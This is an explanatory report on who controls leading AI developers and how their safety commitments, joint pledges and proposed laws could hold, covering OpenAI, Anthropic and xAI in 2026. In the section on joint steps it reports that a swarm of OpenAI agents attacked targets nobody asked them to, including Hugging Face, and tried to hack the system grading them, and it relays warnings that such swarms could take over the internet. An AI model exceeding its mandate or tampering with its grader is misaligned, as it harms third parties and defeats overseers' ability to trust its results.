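In a separate study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. This is close to one of the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy, which applies if AI research by AI doubles the overall rate of progress. METR's estimate covers a narrower set of tasks and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In July Anthropic had specified that the threshold would not apply if AI sped up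 research but other factors slowed it down by as much. The change may be reasonable, but it requires the company to make another difficult judgment about its own models.

### Revenue and standing

None of these developers seems to have suffered serious commercial harm from its restraint. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November was the largest on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a heavy loss. The price is hard to interpret, though, because rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and Amodei had also called for laws that would slow its rivals.

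In early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models that anyone can download, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), despite its lower hacking score. OpenAI's position is less clear. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Shelving the model may have contributed to the lack of growth, but so may competition from other developers. OpenAI, however, says it is growing rapidly.

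Anthropic has lost standing among some of the people who care most about safety. Several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Days later, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them.

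Critics said Anthropic had shown too little restraint. The criticism could still become expensive, because the company has relied on its reputation to recruit staff, and researchers who no longer believe its promises have less reason to choose it over a rival that pays more.

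## Who controls AI developers and can change their commitments

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because a change to its safety policy needs only the board's approval. How long an AI developer's commitments last therefore depends on who chooses its board and who can pressure it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started with legal structures that gave a public purpose some weight against profit. xAI has since dropped its structure, and OpenAI restructured after investors demanded a change.

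### OpenAI's nonprofit and the 2019 cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit can't sell shares, and donations fell far short of what large models cost to train.

In 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

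### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but staff and investors could take away most of what it controlled. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire them. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. If the board had held firm, most of the researchers might have left to do the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority,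 so even a director who cared only about safety could have had good reason to give in.

An independent review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and the board hadn't accused him of releasing a dangerous model, so the dispute wasn't simply between safety and profit. But staff and investors could make the same threat if a board tried to stop a profitable release. How effective it was would depend on how many employees thought the board was wrong.

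### The 2025 conversion

Investors then wrote their demands into contracts. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it didn't restructure as a for-profit company within two years. A 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year.

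OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 the business became a benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The conversion also removed the cap on investors' returns, which had been one of OpenAI's commitments.

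The foundation keeps control through a special class of shares, much as some Danish foundations do. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement, sets out the state's terms. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission or sell the business. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty of a benefit corporation's directors, who must balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit.

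A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. The agreement also requires a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve what the company does about safety and security. OpenAI's managers write its safety framework, but they would presumably need the committee's approval to weaken it substantially.

OpenAI's foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors. The attorney general can't veto these changes under the agreement, but would have time to go to court. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Unlike most benefit corporations, OpenAI therefore has a public official who can sue on behalf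 of the people its mission is meant to serve.

The arrangement's greatest weakness is that the foundation's board can choose to give up its special shares. When the conversion took effect, Altman and every other foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required at least one more director to serve only the foundation within a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether the nonprofit has real control, because the safety committee may not have had to overrule anyone.

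### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued over its turn towards profit. Ruwitch (2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the foundation up to $150 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit business.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury found after about two hours that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged the charity (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, and she thought the evidence supported the jury (Fortune, 2026).

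The outcome leaves the attorneys general as the most likely enforcers of OpenAI's mission. A donor can sue too late, and a donor who owns a competing AI company, as Musk does, may have mixed motives. But the attorneys general are elected officials and may hesitate to act against a large employer. California's agreement with OpenAI refers to thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy.

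### Anthropic's trust

Shareholders normally elect the directors of a benefit corporation, so a director who puts the mission first may lose her seat. Anthropic, also a benefit corporation, tried to solve this in 2023 by setting up the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds special stock that carries no right to profits but lets it elect some of the directors. At first it could elect one of the five directors, and that number was set to rise in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

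The trust has five seats, and its trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. In late October 2026, one seat was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks the four look well suited to corporate governance but less suited to AI safety.

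In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic said this gave trust-appointed directors a majority. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The board then had three directors from the trust and three others, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie, so the trust had lost its majority without any change to the rules.

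According to the same post, before Anthropic listed on the stock market, shareholders could convert the trust's stock into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The trust also has its own governing agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. When the company announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement but didn't disclose how large the majority had to be.

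### The founders' share

When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, its seven founders gained majority control of shareholder votes on general matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on these matters, which include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A company owned by the founders holds this share, which has no right to profits. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

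Supervoting power for Anthropic's founders is meant to protect the company's leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It also leaves those shareholders unable to stop the founders if the founders lose interest in the mission. The trust provides some protection against that, but perhaps not complete protection, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees, who have a special class of voting stock, agree.

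Anthropic's mission is part of its charter. Under Delaware law, the board must propose a change to the charter before shareholders vote on it. The trust's directors can refuse to propose a change if they hold a majority on the board, and the founders can normally block it in the shareholder vote. If both groups favour a new mission, objectors can do little except sue.

Listing made such a lawsuit easier to bring by lowering the stake shareholders need to sue from 2% of the company to $2 million of stock. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives $1.5 trillion as the valuation expected before the listing, which would have made a 2% stake worth $30 billion. Such a case would still be hard to win because the balancing duty is loose.

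### Changing Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy is much easier to change than its charter. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can't veto a change, but it can replace the directors it elected. Version 3.0, which withdrew the promise to pause, took effect two months before the trust's directors first held a majority of board seats. We can't tell whether a board with that majority would have voted differently.

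In April 2026 the trust gained the right to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, to approve the reviewers and to receive regular briefings. It still doesn't approve most reports. The chief executive and the policy officer decide whether the risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the trust.

There is an important exception when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models already pose similar dangers. Both the board and the trust must then approve the report. This gives the trustees a veto when competition is likely to be putting the most pressure on the company's managers. But the veto comes from Anthropic's safety policy, so the board could remove it after consulting the trustees.

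### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. The Decoder reports that state law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's social and environmental impact, and a public report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI dropped this status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. CNBC reported the change in 2025.

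SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. By then xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX (Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI*, 2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed that June, and its AI products now carry the name SpaceXAI, according to *Following the merger*. xAI lost its independence in the merger, but its legal commitment had ended almost two years earlier. There is no sign that the cost of the commitment contributed to xAI's financial trouble.

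| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the board** | The foundation | The trust chooses most directors and the founders the rest | Musk, who controls SpaceX |
| **Who can change the legal mission** | The company, with the foundation's consent | The board and then shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | xAI gave up its public benefit purpose in 2024 |
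| **Who can change the safety policy** | Managers, subject to the foundation's safety committee | The board, after consulting the trust | Managers |
| **Who can sue over the mission** | Attorneys general, or holders of 2% of the shares | Holders of $2 million of stock | Nobody |

### The need for capital

AI developers have had to raise outside money repeatedly, and at each round investors can ask for changes that they had no power to impose before. OpenAI's investors had no vote in 2024, but they could make their money conditional on a new structure. A developer funded entirely by one owner has even less bargaining power. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, which bought the company in 2014 and ended the talks in 2021.

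Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers and potential lenders. Amazon and Google supply it with computing power and hold mainly nonvoting shares. Under one agreement, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If a delayed release caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose funding as well as sales. The chipmaker Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic $42 billion towards the rent on its chips, at 9% interest that is added to the debt. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

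Long contracts for computing power also make pausing more expensive. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year and has promised to pay $80 billion for computers. If holding back a model cuts its revenue by 30%, it is $10 billion short before paying any staff. A developer that rented computers by the month could reduce its computing costs too. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has future leases worth $417 billion. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

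Anthropic is in a stronger position than those figures suggest. Mowshowitz notes that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company then kept about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private share sale. With that much cash, it could refuse a bad offer from any one investor. Listing also lets it raise money from thousands of investors instead of a few suppliers. But the wealth of employees who hold stock now changes daily with the share price. OpenAI's staff did not support their board in 2023. Anthropic employees who joined for the mission might support a costly delay, but they would have more to lose by doing so.

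OpenAI is still private. In September 2026 Altman said it would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Being private spares OpenAI the pressure of a public share price, but it must still satisfy private investors.

### Whether these structures can hold

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe how a company can lose its principles even if its shareholders share them, which they call *amoral drift*. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each while it keeps a costly restraint, and a buyer who would end the restraint offers $105. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $5,000 by selling. She would give up $20,000 to save the restraint if the decision were hers alone. But if there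 is only a one in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide the outcome, refusing to sell is worth $2 to her on average, so she sells. Others reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even if every shareholder would have preferred it to fail.

Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on company policy, since a shareholder can vote for restraint without giving up a personal premium. Such a vote would have little effect at Anthropic, where the founders hold the majority. But the founders' share and the trust make a hostile takeover of Anthropic very difficult, as the foundation's veto does at OpenAI, so drift at these companies is more likely to begin with investors, suppliers, employees or the people in control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea of drift to AI developers and expresses doubt that their unusual structures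 can contain the pressure for profit. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, reached a similar view after Altman's return in 2023.

The case for optimism is that directors respond to whoever can remove them. If trustees who own no shares choose most of the board, a director can vote for an expensive delay without fearing that investors will replace her. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also sees value in the benefit corporation form. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), he says the form is meant to prevent what happened at Twitter in 2022, when directors had to accept Musk's high bid whatever they thought of him as an owner.

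Gadinis argues in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test* (2026) that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The trust's right to request an outside review could become part of that machinery. But the policy currently allows such a review to be private, so the public and most shareholders might never learn the findings.

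## Conditional and joint safety commitments among AI developers

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it kept a narrower promise that applies only if its rivals are far behind or comparably careful. OpenAI had adopted a clause in 2025 that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. In autumn 2026, several leading developers began making joint safety promises.

### A race in which caution costs speed

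In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) explain why a developer might make its restraint conditional on its rivals'. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its speed is *x* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

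A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. The table shows the average chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

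| Teams | *e* = 1, capabilities unknown | *e* = 1, capabilities public | *e* = 0.5, capabilities unknown | *e* = 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

Each additional team competing to build AI makes a disaster more likely. Disaster is also more likely, on average, when teams know how capable everyone is, because teams in a close race cut their precautions. But a leader that knows it is far ahead can be completely safe without losing its lead.

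Suppose that two teams have an enmity of 1 and don't know their capabilities. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If only one team raises its level to 1, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5% and its expected payoff halves, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. If both raise their level to 1, there is no disaster and each team's expected payoff is 0.5. Each team would therefore accept a restraint that also bound the other, but either could raise its expected payoff to 0.54 by secretly cutting its level to about 0.82.

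The model has a single race and a single prize. Real developers sell one AI system after another, and a company in second place can still earn billions, so the model may exaggerate the pressure to cut corners on safety.

### Anthropic's three conditions

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI-driven research has dramatically sped up progress.

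If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. For example, if it were six months ahead and needed nine months to finish its safeguards, it would have to wait for part of that time but could then go ahead with the safeguards unfinished.

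If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must also match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.

In the remaining scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that one of a competitor's safety measures is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match that measure, but doesn't necessarily have to delay anything.

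| Situation | Duty to delay under the appendix |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's model is not highly capable | None |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Until the model is safe enough or the lead is gone |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | Until Anthropic matches them |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | None |
| Rivals are close, and the evidence about their safeguards is unclear | None that is certain; Anthropic uses its judgment |
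| A rival has a better and affordable measure | None |

Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival, although close races seem to be the most dangerous in the model. It could still choose to pause, but it admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which scenario applies.

If every developer adopted only the matching clause, they could all be strict or all be lax without breaking a promise. To prevent them all from being lax, at least one developer has to be strict without waiting for the others. The two clinics that prescribe opioids faced the same problem.

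### OpenAI's exception

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This applies only to the kind of risk that system poses. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

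Both companies' clauses make restraint depend on what rivals do, but they set opposite defaults for when the evidence about rivals is uncertain. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has changed the situation, while Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has evidence that a condition applies. OpenAI's condition is also easier to check, because anyone can see a rival release a product, whereas Anthropic has to find out what its rivals will soon build.

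The 2025 wording may not last. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. The framework may become stricter in other ways. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to put such practices into writing.

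### Joint steps in the autumn of 2026

Two events gave developers a reason to act together. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. An Anthropic researcher also resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

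Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Berkowitz reports that within nine hours the heads of the other three leading laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Neither the essay nor the endorsements created a joint duty, but Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

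Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay in which Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Musk suggested that developers test one another's models, and wanted three or four Chinese companies to take part. His proposal resembles the nuclear industry's system of having staff from other companies' plants carry out inspections, but it lacks the links to an insurer and a regulator that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has.

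On 29 September six companies signed an agreement at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

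The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to being able to shut models down, even during training or internal use. Developers also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, though the promise on standards adds little where no such standards exist.

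| Step | Companies | Main duties | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statements of 12 September** | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | None jointly | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | None |
| **Standards body** | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (in talks) | Testing before release, if they agree | The new body | Undecided |
| **White House agreement** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | An independent auditor at each company | None |
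| **Paris Call** | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | None |

The list of signatories to the Paris Call changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and remained open to others. The Dutch government's list of 10 November had nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer among them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

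Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. The White House agreement has the firmer promise of outside checks, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Rivals may learn nothing from these audits, whereas INPO tells the heads of the other nuclear companies how each plant scored. Neither document limits how fast a company may develop its models, so a signatory could keep every promise while racing its competitors.

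### Rivals outside the agreement

Leading Chinese developers are some months behind the American ones and have signed neither document. Amodei accepts that this limits how much democracies can slow down, because if they delayed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese government would overtake them.

The size of the lead determines how long a slowdown could last. Suppose that American developers are three months ahead and slow to half speed while their Chinese rivals do not slow down. The lead would be gone in six months. If the Americans slowed by only a quarter, it would last a year. The lead would last longer if the followers depend on copying the leaders' published work, because they would then slow down too.

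Amodei therefore wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. In his second essay, he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

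Open-weight models create a further difficulty because anyone can download them, users can remove their safeguards, and developers can't recall them. The Paris Call acknowledges this danger but also aims to preserve open models' benefits for research, and it requires nothing specific.

### Antitrust and secrecy

Even among American companies, an agreement to slow down could break antitrust law, as part of the broadcasters' advertising code did. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman, however, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Both can be right, because each company can admit evaluators or delay a model on its own, but a shared limit on progress would require an agreement. Congress removed a similar obstacle for broadcasters in 1990 with a temporary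 exemption.

Each company would also need to know whether the others were complying. A product release is public, but a training run takes place on private computers, and a developer may use the resulting model internally for months. As with other industry codes, companies are more tempted to cheat the longer they can hide it.

Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay. Amodei considers them key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator with access to several developers could confirm that each was keeping its promises without revealing the developers' methods. These findings might also supply the strong evidence about competitors that Anthropic's policy requires. Reports about capabilities may be better kept private, since teams in the race model cut their precautions when they learn that the race is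 close.

Evaluators who find a problem may be unable to make anyone fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, ways to report failures to outsiders and a requirement to fix what it finds. Without these, she said, the testing could become a "checkbox exercise".

### Holding a company to its own policy

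A law can punish a company for breaking its published policy without deciding what the policy should contain. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It defines large developers as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

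SB 53 makes a company's public promise legally binding, but only until the company changes it. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause, which it could do because the law lets developers rewrite their frameworks. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million, or roughly ten minutes of OpenAI's reported revenue of about $50 billion a year.

The law may even encourage vaguer promises. A developer risks a fine if it commits to pausing at a precise threshold and then goes ahead, but it runs little risk if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures". Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document the law covers. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some legal requirements, but that the company addresses SB 53's definitions of risk in separate compliance frameworks. Breaching the voluntary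 policy might therefore not violate SB 53.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. A developer that signs it agrees to set limits on serious risks, to go ahead with a model only if it judges those risks acceptable, and to show its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer still sets its own risk limits, though the regulator can challenge them.

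Courts may also apply older laws to AI developers. Duball describes a class action in which the plaintiffs rely on a California statute against unauthorised computer access to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. They cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

### What new laws would add

Amodei argued in his first essay that a slowdown would have helped little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models show them, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In his November essay, he proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader limits on the pace of development.

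The speed limit and the pacing rules would add most to existing law, because they would restrict development even if a company's own policy didn't. They would also bind American competitors jointly, so no developer would have to guess whether the others would wait. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research is a small voluntary version of the speed limit.

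In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. But he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so a law based on them might make an inadequate standard universal.

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating AI before it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

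- The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI backed the proposal in September, when it would have required developers to admit outside evaluators.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to others without being told to. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

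The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan, but eighteen months is a long wait if he is right that a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months of his September essay.

### Whether the leaders gain from the rules

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect them from competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Karpf favours regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

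Leading companies can gain from costly rules. A $20 million annual audit would cost a company with $50 billion in sales 0.04% of its revenue, but a company with $100 million in sales 20%. A limit on every company's progress could also stop a challenger from overtaking the leader.

Legislators can reduce large companies' advantage by exempting small ones, as SB 53 does. Anthropic's policy likewise recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. A limit that applies only to the most advanced models slows the leaders while others catch up. Sacks himself warned that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that a slowdown would entrench the leaders, unless the rules restrict American challengers but not Chinese ones.

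Amodei's proposal also would not replace stricter state laws or limit lawsuits, though a company seeking protection would probably want both. Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge in November by delaying its next training run before any law required it. None of this shows Anthropic's motives are pure, but a rule that helps the company could still make AI safer. The risk of capture is a reason to keep the leading developers from writing the standards or choosing the inspectors, but the White House agreement lets them do both.
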